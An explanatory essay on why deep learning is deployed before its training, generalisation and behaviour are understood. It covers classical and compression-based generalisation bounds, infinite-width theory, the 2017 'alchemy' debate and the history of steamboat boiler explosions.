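# Why deep learning is deployed before it is well understood, and what drives the investment in it

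## What deep learning is and what it means to understand it

Deep learning is a way of making software in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules themselves. They build a neural network, which is an adjustable mathematical function with many layers, and run an automatic procedure that uses a large number of examples to adjust the function until its outputs are close to the ones they want. Image recognition, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, chatbots such as ChatGPT and programs that write code all use deep learning. Researchers wrote the procedure and know it in full, but they know much less about why it works as well as it does, and often very little about what the finished function is doing. Companies still sell these systems, investors fund larger ones, and governments use them.

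### A network with one weight

The building block is the neuron, which despite its name is a short piece of arithmetic. It takes some numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation function:

ν(x) = σ(w·x + b)

A common choice of σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training may change.

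The smallest possible network is one neuron with a single weight w and no bias. Such a network can predict the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by w. Suppose the engineers have records of two sales, with areas in hundreds of square metres and prices in hundreds of thousands of euros. A flat of area 1 sold for 2, and a flat of area 2 sold for 4. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1, so the network first predicts prices of 1 and 2, which are too low by 1 and 2. Squaring these errors and averaging them gives a single number, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. This is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

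The next step takes a little calculus. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and here it comes to −5. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. So the procedure raises w, by the size of the gradient times a small constant, the learning rate, which the engineer picks. With a learning rate of 0.1 the weight goes from 1 to 1.5 and the loss drops from 2.5 to 0.625. A second step gives w = 1.75 and a loss of about 0.16, a third w = 1.875 and about 0.04. Networks with billions of parameters follow the same basic rule, with θ standing for all the parameters at once, L for the loss and η for the learning rate:

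θ(next) = θ(now) − η∇L(θ(now))

The engineers want to predict prices for flats that have not sold yet, not just get a low loss on two old sales, so they keep some sales out of training and use them as test data. Suppose the test flat has area 3 and sold for 5.5. After three steps the network predicts 5.625, which is close. If training continues, w rises towards 2 and the loss on the two training flats falls towards zero, but the prediction for the test flat gets worse, moving towards 6.

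A network generalises when it does well on data outside its training set, and it has overfitted when it does well only on its training data. Overfitting does little harm in a network with one weight, but a network with many weights can fit every training point and still be badly wrong between them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) sets out the standard measure of generalisation, which compares the average loss on new data with the average loss on the training data. The network generalises if the loss on new data is not much larger.

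### From flat prices to language models

In pretraining, a large language model is given a passage of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. The loss is high when the actual next word had a low probability. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can use an immense number of examples from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The largest models had up to a trillion parameters by March 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*.

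Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers may then train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images for a model that will work with scans. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and its parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Since the start of 2025, according to the report, improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

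People choose the architecture, the data, the scoring and the learning rate, but nobody at any stage writes a rule for how to summarise a contract. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts this with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that in, whereas when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. He borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, used the same image when he spoke to VandeHei and Allen (2026) for *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the news site Axios.

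The image is accurate about how networks are designed, but it somewhat misleadingly suggests that their contents are hidden. A developer can read every number in a network at any moment of its training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point and argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. In the toy network, w = 1.875 clearly means 1,875 euros per square metre. A single weight among a trillion usually can't be interpreted this way, because its effect depends on a great many others. The usual name for these models, "black box", refers only to this difficulty.

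### Four questions under one name

The question "Do we understand deep learning?" combines at least four questions: why training succeeds, why the trained model generalises, what computation it performs, and what it will do in a situation nobody tested. People who disagree about the answer are often answering different questions.

One open question is why training works. In the flat-price example, the loss plotted against w is a bowl, so sensible downhill steps lead to the bottom. The loss of a deep network can have hollows and level passes where a downhill procedure might stop far short of the best setting, and Petersen and Zech note that there is generally no guarantee against this. Yet in practice the procedure tends to reach a useful setting. The universal approximation theorem doesn't explain why. It proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network comes as close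 as one likes, but not that gradient steps would find that network. An engineer who knew why training succeeds could calculate the learning rate and the shape of the network before paying for a large run, instead of relying heavily on trial and error as engineers do now.

A network can succeed in training and still fail to generalise. MIT Technology Review reports that two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, saw this when they tried to get a language model to do addition. Their models memorised the sums in the training set and failed on new ones. The pair then accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and came back to find a model that could add. Textbook theory had not led them to expect this. Classical statistics ties the risk of overfitting to the number of parameters, and its guarantees become uninformative when a network has more parameters than training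 examples, as modern networks normally do. An explanation of generalisation would let engineers work out which data, and how much, a model needs to reach a given error rate on new cases.

Suppose the model adds correctly. It may have stored a large table of answers, it may carry digits from column to column as schoolchildren do, or it may use a method no person would think of. A test made up of short sums may not distinguish these computations, though they could give different results on longer sums. Interpretability research looks inside trained models to find out how they produce their outputs, but so far it has recovered such mechanisms only in part. An engineer who knew the computation could trace a wrong answer to the part of the network that caused it and repair that part, instead of retraining the model without knowing whether that would fix the error.

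Generalisation is different from what a model will do in an untested situation, though the two are easy to confuse. The textbook definition assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, and it measures average performance. For a model trained on flat prices in one town, it covers another flat in that town, but not a castle or the same flat after a market crash. In effect, it also leaves out cases so rare that they hardly move the average. Some users also deliberately look for inputs that make a model fail. Petersen and Zech describe adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing while the network misclassifies them.

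The difficulty is wider for general-purpose models, since nobody can list in advance what people will ask of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how a system will perform, or what risks it will pose, in real use. An engineer who could make such predictions could state a system's limits in advance, like a bridge's load rating. According to Amodei, the lack of such stated limits already keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses.

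Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory, explains that this is true even within the mathematics. Results on what networks can represent, what training finds and how well the outcome generalises constrain one another, but none is sufficient alone. The gap between the mathematics and a particular model is larger still, since a complete theory of gradient steps would not show how a given chatbot does addition. Simon and colleagues liken the theory of training to physics and interpretability to biology, because the two study the same thing at different levels.

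The four also don't matter equally to everyone. A company that wants to sell a model needs some assurance about situations it has not tested, and it can try to get that by testing more of them. It can manage without knowing why the loss went down. Someone who has to rule out a rare and disastrous behaviour can't rely on testing alone, since no finite list of tests covers every case, and will find it hard to avoid asking what the model computes.

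### Internal and external deployment

Deployment means putting a model to real use. In external deployment, customers or the public use the model through an app or through a programming interface that lets other companies build on it. In internal deployment, the company that made the model uses it itself. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the developing organisation. They distinguish it from development because the system is already doing work, whether or not the company later sells it. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

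A company's staff and its outside customers may use quite different versions of the same underlying model. Customers typically get a version trained to refuse harmful requests, with content filters and logged access. Staff may run a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and they may let it read the company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs. External use also produces evidence about how the model behaves in untested situations, because users complain, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use gives outsiders no comparable evidence, so they learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Outsiders therefore have to guess, in part, how much safeguards differ inside the companies, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concedes. Companies that do not systematically test internal systems before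 using them are likely to find the faults only after something has failed.

The definition of internal deployment is disputed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term for models that carry out privileged tasks within a laboratory, such as doing AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, and proposes "unreleased models" for those that are merely not public. A broader definition covers any real use of a model by the company that built it. This would include a model that is on public sale and also runs its maker's experiments, which Kwon and Casper's definition excludes through the word "exclusively".

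### 2012 to 2026

Use and spending grew enormously over these years, while the four questions stayed largely open.

- **2012:** AlexNet, a deep network, clearly outperformed every competing approach in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify what is in photographs. The early consensus among mathematicians, as Petersen and Zech recall it, was "We do not understand why this technology works so well!"
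- **2016:** In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading player of the board game Go, a result that many researchers had thought decades away. In the same year Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published a paper with the title "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization".
- **2020:** AlphaFold transformed the prediction of protein structures, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared.
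- **2021:** Zhang and colleagues published their paper again and added one word to the title, "(Still)".
- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **March 2024:** MIT Technology Review asked Zhang whether the title still held. "Kind of yes and no," he replied.
- **February 2026:** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted almost a billion users of general-purpose AI and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in infrastructure, and described the inner workings of the models as poorly understood.
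- **April 2026:** Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory to arrive, called present understanding "primitive".
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. VandeHei and Allen reported the next day that every leading laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing.
- **7 October 2026:** OpenAI announced the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT.
- **17 November 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. By the company's own figures, which Rojas (2026) gives in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, the new Astra scored 5.2 points above the September model on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

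## How much of deep learning is understood

Before deep learning became dominant, researchers had theorems that explained fairly well why a trained program does well on examples it has never seen. These theorems give no information about modern networks, and theorists have been looking for a replacement since about 2016. Some think a good one was already in the literature, and others think one is now being developed. Sceptics doubt that a new theory will be of much use.

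### The classical guarantee

According to the old explanation, a model picked before anyone looks at the data may, by luck, do better on the training examples than on new ones, but a large gap is very unlikely when there are many examples. Training, however, searches a class of models for one that fits, and the larger the class, the more likely it is that some model in it fits by accident. So any guarantee about performance on new examples must get weaker as the class grows.

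Write R̂(h) for the share of training examples that a model h gets wrong, and R(h) for the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. Let H be a finite class of models and n the number of training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every h in H at once:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the general form of the result, in which a measure of capacity replaces the count |H|. Capacity is roughly how flexibly a class can fit any training set. A guarantee for the whole class exists if and only if its capacity is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. This gave statisticians a mathematical reason to prefer simple classes of models.

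For a neural network, H contains every possible setting of the weights. If a network has 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, H has 2 to the power of about 53 million members. With 50,000 training images, the square root comes to about 19, so the theorem's upper limit on the network's error rate for new images is about 1,900 per cent. This limit is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Bringing the gap down to ten percentage points would require a network with only about 45 parameters.

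A defender of the theory could answer that the count is too crude. Training may reach only a small, well-behaved part of the class, which a better measure of capacity would show.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that defence in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. They trained each network on the true labels, then again on a copy of the data with every label replaced by one drawn at random, so that a photograph of a ship might be labelled a frog. The images, the network and the training settings stayed the same. The random labels left nothing to learn, so they expected training to stall or at least slow down a great deal.

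It did neither. The table shows the percentage of images each network got wrong when trained without the usual methods for preventing overfitting. With true labels, all four networks had zero training error.

| Network in Zhang and colleagues | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (reduced) | 1,649,402 | 14.25 | 0.00 | 90.22 |
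| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61 | 0.00 | 89.52 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |

The networks memorised tens of thousands of random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with over a million images and a thousand categories, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels without having its settings adjusted for the task. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily as the share of randomised labels increased.

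This rules out a whole family of explanations. Suppose a theorem guarantees that training error and test error differ by at most ε for every network of a given design, and suppose ε depends only on the design and the number of images. The theorem has to hold for random labels too, since a source that attaches labels at random is still a source. There the Inception network had a training error of 0 and a test error of 90 per cent, so ε must be at least 0.9. But the same ε applies to the true labels, because nothing in it depends on labels. For the real task, then, the theorem can guarantee an error of at most 90 per cent, and guessing does as well as that. (The theorem permits rare exceptions, but the same thing happened with every design in the table.)

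Facts about the training procedure that hold for any data do not help either, because the procedure was the same in both runs. Another possible explanation was that engineers limit overfitting by training the network on randomly cropped copies of the images and penalising large weights. The Inception network got 10.95 per cent of test images wrong with both methods and 14.25 per cent with neither, so they help, but the network generalises quite well without them.

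An explanation therefore has to include the data or the particular model that training produced. The data alone can't explain the results in the true-label column, because all four networks were trained on the same images and fitted them perfectly, yet one got 14 per cent of new images wrong and another 49 per cent.

### Double descent

In the textbook account of overfitting, test error follows a U-shaped curve as engineers add parameters. It first falls, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because the model starts to fit the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to a second fall in test error. The error peaks at about the point where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again if engineers keep adding parameters.

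Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces this curve, known as double descent, with a linear model that is simple enough to calculate. The model has to predict a number y, and each of its d features is y plus some independent noise. Let there be 100 training examples, let y average zero, and let y and the noise both have variance 1. The model picks its weights by least squares, and if many settings fit equally well it takes the one with the smallest weights. For d below 99, the expected squared error on new examples is

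99 / [(1 + d)(99 − d)]

The expected error is 0.51 with one feature. It falls to a minimum of 0.04 at 49 features, then rises to 1 at 98, where the model does no better than always guessing zero. Around 100 features, the expected error has no finite value. Beyond that, a different formula applies and the error falls again, to roughly 0.01 with 200 features and 0.001 with 1,000.

The peak occurs because, with about 100 features, essentially only one setting of the weights fits all 100 examples, including their noise, and that setting tends to have very large weights. With 1,000 features, infinitely many settings fit. The one with the smallest weights spreads weight across all the features, so their noise largely cancels out. The textbook picture was wrong to treat the number of parameters as the measure of complexity.

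Double descent is still known as one of the great mysteries of deep learning, though it probably deserves that reputation least. Wilson traces it to 1989 and to models that are not deep. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, add that it rarely causes problems in practice. The peak in test error is not expected to appear with ordinary precautions, such as stopping training early, and it generally doesn't appear when researchers train language models of increasing size. Many large language models don't have more parameters than training data.

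### Compression as an explanation

Wilson's main claim is that theorists had a suitable theorem for decades and overlooked it. The term ln |H| in the classical bound treats every model in the class alike. Suppose instead that someone gives each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. For errors between 0 and 1 the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

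If all the weights are equal, this is the classical bound again, a point that *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes too. But the weights may also favour models with short descriptions. If a compressed file of C(h) bits is enough to reconstruct the model, then a suitable choice of weights gives

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h)

The guarantee now depends on the specific model that training produced. To calculate it, an engineer trains the network, notes the training error, compresses the network as far as possible, and puts the size of the compressed file into the formula. The guarantee can be good even for a huge network if the network compresses well.

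This bound correctly guarantees nothing for a network trained on random labels. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in effect contains them, and no compression method can on average store them in fewer than about 166,000 bits. For that size, the formula gives a gap of more than 100 percentage points. A network trained on true labels can be far more compressible, because those labels follow from regularities in the pictures.

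The requirements are still severe. With 50,000 images, a gap of ten percentage points requires a file of about 1,400 bits, less than two hundred letters of ordinary text. Refined versions of the theorem, called PAC-Bayes, need fewer bits. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95 per cent probability, a network with millions of parameters gets at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images wrong. This guarantee is respectable, and capacity bounds offer nothing comparable.

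The bound shows that the mathematics never contradicted what the networks do, which answers a good part of the puzzle of 2016. But an engineer can calculate it only for a finished network. It certifies that the network will do well on new images, though it doesn't explain why training ended at a setting that compresses, out of 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. Larger networks even seem to compress into smaller files after training than small networks do, and Wilson calls the reason an open question.

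Flat regions in the space of weights, where many weights can change without much harm to the loss, may help explain why trained networks generalise. Networks in these regions need a less exact description, and the regions take up a growing share of the space as networks get larger, so almost any search is likely to end in one. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a setting with low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the normal way. If this holds generally, gradient descent matters more for its speed than for any bias toward particular solutions.

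Sterkenburg and colleagues object to such appeals to simplicity. They argue that the classical theory had a theorem linking the simplicity of a class of models to generalisation, while the newer accounts call an individual model simple because it has small weights or a short description, and no theorem links those properties to success on new data. The objection looks sound for small weights. It needs some adjustment for compression, because Wilson's inequality is a theorem that applies to individual models. But the theorem holds for any weighting P(h) of the models that is fixed in advance, including one that favours an odd collection of convoluted models. Short descriptions do well because natural images and text contain regularities that networks can exploit. This is a fact about the world that doesn't follow from the theorem, and Wilson cites experimental evidence for it.

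### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists have to follow training step by step to find out why it reaches the solution it does. They can do this most completely for networks of infinite width.

Take the one-weight network for flat prices again. A training step that raises the prediction for a flat of area 1 by one unit raises the prediction for a flat of area 3 by three units, since both predictions depend on the same w. In a network with many weights, the corresponding quantity is

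K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

where f is the network's output, θ₀ its weights at the start, and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly a training step on x′ moves the prediction for x. For the flats it is just the product of the two areas.

In an ordinary network this quantity changes all the time, because the weights change, and so nobody can calculate far ahead. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the difficulty disappears in a certain limit. If the width goes to infinity and the starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, as they do in common practice, then each weight hardly moves during training. There are so many of them that the output still changes a lot. K stays fixed, and a straight-line approximation describes the network throughout:

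f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

With squared errors, the loss is then bowl-shaped, as it was with one weight. Training is certain to reach the bottom of the bowl if the steps are small enough, and theorists can calculate the trained network and its expected error on new data.

Unfortunately, the limit removes much of what needed explaining. Simon and colleagues stress that the hidden layers of such a network learn nothing. For a given picture, they produce practically the same numbers after training as they did with their random starting weights. Real networks develop features, which are internal quantities that track something useful about the input, so they often need much less data than the kernel calculation predicts. The limit also removes the local minima and saddle points where training might have got stuck.

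Theorists have since found another limit. If they shrink the last layer by 1/width instead, the weights have to move further to produce the same output, and the hidden layers do learn. The mathematics is harder, and each case that theorists can solve covers only part of the behaviour. Many still suspect that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates continuous air by dividing it into boxes. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis and admit that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit from finite size that engineers could get in no other way.

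### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. It would predict averages and other coarse quantities during training, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They offer five lines of evidence. Some simplified networks have exact solutions, and infinite limits give insight into finite networks. Simple formulas describe some measurements on real networks, including the scaling laws that relate loss to size and data. Theorists can isolate the effects of some training settings. Networks of different designs often end up with similar abilities and similar internal representations, though recent work shows that how similar they appear depends a good deal on the measure used.

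One of the formulas concerns the size of the steps. In the flat-price example, the curvature of the loss is 5, and training goes wrong if the learning rate η exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, or 0.4. At η = 0.5, the weight jumps from 1 to 3.5 and then to −0.25, further from the right answer each time. In a deep network, the curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when each step uses all the training data, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. Theorists can now explain in some detail why the curvature stops rising at that level, but they can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

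The result with the clearest practical use is about choosing the learning rate for a large network. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of n neurons in the layer below, each equal to 1, and one training step raises all n weights by 0.01. The sum rises by 1 if n = 100 but by 100 if n = 10,000, because the changes all add in the same direction. A learning rate that suits the narrow network therefore ruins training in the wide one unless the engineer divides it by 100.

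Yang and Hu worked out rules of this kind for all the layers at once. They wrote the learning rate as a constant times a power of the width and looked for the powers that keep training stable and effective as the width goes to infinity. They found that the hidden layers either stay frozen, as in the kernel limit, or learn. The rules for the second case are called maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In a 2022 experiment with transformers, the type of network behind language models, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under μP as the networks got wider, whereas it fell under the standard rules. A developer can therefore find a good learning rate on a narrow network, which costs less to train, and use it for a wide one.

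Even here the theory is incomplete. Its proofs cover what happens as the width goes to infinity, but the method is useful only if the best learning rate becomes nearly constant at widths people use. It does, but researchers can only partly explain why. More broadly, Simon and colleagues write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

### The sceptics

*Quick Paper Review*, a forum post responding to Simon and colleagues, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The reviewer considers μP an exception, but says people could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers who work on language models told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them.

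The remark about toy models is fair, since the sum over n neurons above already gives the main idea. But a short calculation is still theory, and showing that only two behaviours are possible took a more general analysis. The complaint about usefulness is stronger, though it rests on private conversations, and Simon and colleagues can point to a few other applications, including new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data.

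Another objection is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades and failed. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth studying are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that most sciences took decades to mature. These points are true, but they would also be true if there were no theory to find. Their better argument is that the method has changed, and theorists now measure networks and look for regularities. The behaviour of the curvature was discovered this way.

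Simon and colleagues answer the objection that language models are far too complicated for the theory by arguing that engineers can use a theory of one part without a theory of the whole, and μP supports their argument. They concede that a complete account of such models will take considerable time. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics would fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded completely, because it isn't meant to explain which algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely accept this and leave that question to interpretability. Their hope that the two fields will support each other is reasonable, but so far it rests mainly on a comparison with physics and biology.

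A commenter on the review argues that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about the best models, the complexity may lie in the data, and theorists should study that. The random-label experiment partly supports this, since changing only the labels raised the test error from 14 to 90 per cent. But the network matters too, because the table also includes networks that fitted the same true labels perfectly and differed by 35 points on new images. The reviewer makes the same point by noting that a rock does not generalise, however much data it gets. Simon and colleagues say that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and this evidence supports them.

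Their weakest reply, in the reviewer's opinion, is to the suggestion that AI will work out the theory before people do. They expect human experts to stay involved for a transitional period, and they argue that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The second point is a good reason to want a theory that people can understand, but it isn't evidence about who will find it.

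### Where the first two questions stand

Researchers have found some reliable regularities in training, such as how large a step a network tolerates and how the learning rate should change with width, but they have no general explanation of why training succeeds. They can't derive, for a realistic network, why gradient descent reduces the loss as far as it does. When they train the same network twice from different starting points, they can often connect the two results by a path along which the loss stays close to zero, so the separate minima that people used to worry about may be connected. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) writes that this fact defies explanation and that previous theoretical accounts of it fail, then proposes a preliminary account based on how the weights evolve.

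More is known about why trained networks generalise. Compression bounds can guarantee a limit on a network's error on new data, even when the network could memorise any training set, and for some image classifiers this limit is fairly close to the actual error. But nobody can predict from a dataset and a network design, before training, how well the trained network will compress or how many mistakes it will make.

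When developers plot a model's loss against its size or the amount of data on logarithmic scales, they get a nearly straight line whose slope is the exponent of the scaling law. They currently find the slope by training a series of smaller models and fitting a line to the results. Predicting it from first principles would go a long way towards settling whether a theory of deep learning is possible, and Simon and colleagues regard this as a decisive test for any theory of scaling. In April 2026 they wrote that no framework could do it reliably in realistic settings, though Cagnetta and colleagues had made progress.

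To convince a sceptic, theorists would have to measure the statistics of a new dataset and publish the predicted exponent for a given design and optimiser before anyone trained a model on it. The same method would have to work for text, images and proteins. Repeated failure would also be informative. If the exponent turned out to depend on details that nobody can measure without training the models, the sceptics would have the stronger case, and developers would go on finding the exponent as they do now.

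## The dispute over whether practice should run ahead of theory

Engineers can find a scaling exponent by fitting a line to trial runs, without a theory. In December 2017 researchers argued in public about how far the field should keep relying on such methods. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). Yann LeCun of Facebook, who had helped make deep learning work, replied that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong.

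### The charge of alchemy

By alchemy Rahimi and Recht meant a way of working that gets practical results by trial and error, without an account of why they occur. They explained themselves a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). One of their examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers during training. They wrote that nobody understood it and that it worked amazingly well. (Rahimi had panicked on stage and left out the compliment.)

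Other examples concerned the fragility of training. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes only the rounding, but this could send gradient descent to a very different set of weights. In another example, a colleague found that a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht acknowledged that this was an ordinary software bug, so it was a weaker example.

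Rahimi and Recht also had a more general complaint, that the whole field had kept the network designs that gradient descent could train and built new ones from them. Suppose an engineer tries twenty designs, keeps the three that gradient descent can train, and bases the next twenty on those. After some years the surviving designs suit gradient descent, so its success with them is no evidence that it has a special power to learn. A procedure that reduces the training error faster can give a worse test error on the same networks, so engineers can't improve the training procedure and the network design separately.

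They wanted simple theorems and simple experiments, of the controlled kind that physicists run. They did not want the field to slow down, nor were they mainly asking for more mathematics. The random-label experiment, from a paper Recht co-wrote, is a good example of the kind of experiment they wanted.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun claimed that engineering artefacts had "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". In his examples, the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He reasoned that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance, so somebody has to build the thing first.

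LeCun used the history of neural networks to argue that insisting on theory first does harm. No theorem guaranteed that training them would succeed, but it often did. According to LeCun, researchers still abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. The methods he disparaged included "1957-style random feature methods", and the prize-winning paper was about random features.

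The demand for proofs did real harm in those ten years, but it is hard to judge how much. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, regards faster hardware and large datasets as crucial to the later success of neural networks, and it is not clear that more open-minded theorists would have produced either sooner.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods speed the field up and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He now described the problem as one of teaching. LeCun had probably become good at building deep networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else, but newcomers could not easily pick up this skill because researchers talked about entire models and seldom about the small building blocks.

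After this exchange, both sides agreed that practice may come first. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, also agreed but defended searching under the light, since someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, may do well to start where they can see. The two sides still disagreed about whether the field put enough effort into explanation. LeCun's history is relevant to that question only if explanations usually arrive before the lack of them does much harm.

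### Which usually comes first

LeCun's list is selective. Radio did come before information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Nguyen writes the opposite, that reliable technology typically comes from theoretical understanding, but the examples given, spaceflight and semiconductors, are also selective. A fair test would need a list of technologies that neither side had picked, with the dates when each became reliable and when someone explained it.

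In April 2025 Amodei claimed that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which conflicts with LeCun's claim. If LeCun is right, deep learning is a normal young technology and people can expect the explanation to follow, but if Amodei is right, we can infer little about its future from older technologies. We can check both claims against steam engines and aircraft, which LeCun named, and drugs, which he did not.

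### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines from 1712, and James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Sadi Carnot analysed how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and thermodynamics took its modern form around 1850. LeCun is therefore right that the engine came before the theory. But Carnot's theory concerned efficiency. Why boilers burst was a separate question, and many people died because engineers did not know the answer.

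The historian Louis Hunter estimated that boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft economic history paper by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), gives yearly rates and traffic for the western rivers. The table below adds up its yearly figures by period. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

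| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 18 |
| 1847–51 | 0.87 | 10.5 | 163 |
| 1853–60 | 0.23 | 2.8 | 72 |

Between the first two periods, explosions per mile fell by about three-quarters, although engineers were still confused about what caused them. Mechanics kept making small improvements to a design that had settled by the end of the 1830s, such as adding a separate water pump. The older pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning, so most explosions happened at or near docks. Engineers knew that low water was dangerous, but not that the exposed metal became hot and weak.

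Trial and error thus made steamboats much safer per mile. Yet the number of people killed each year rose ninefold, because traffic grew about seventeenfold. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the technology from the same figures, depending on whether they considered the risk of a single trip or the total number of deaths.

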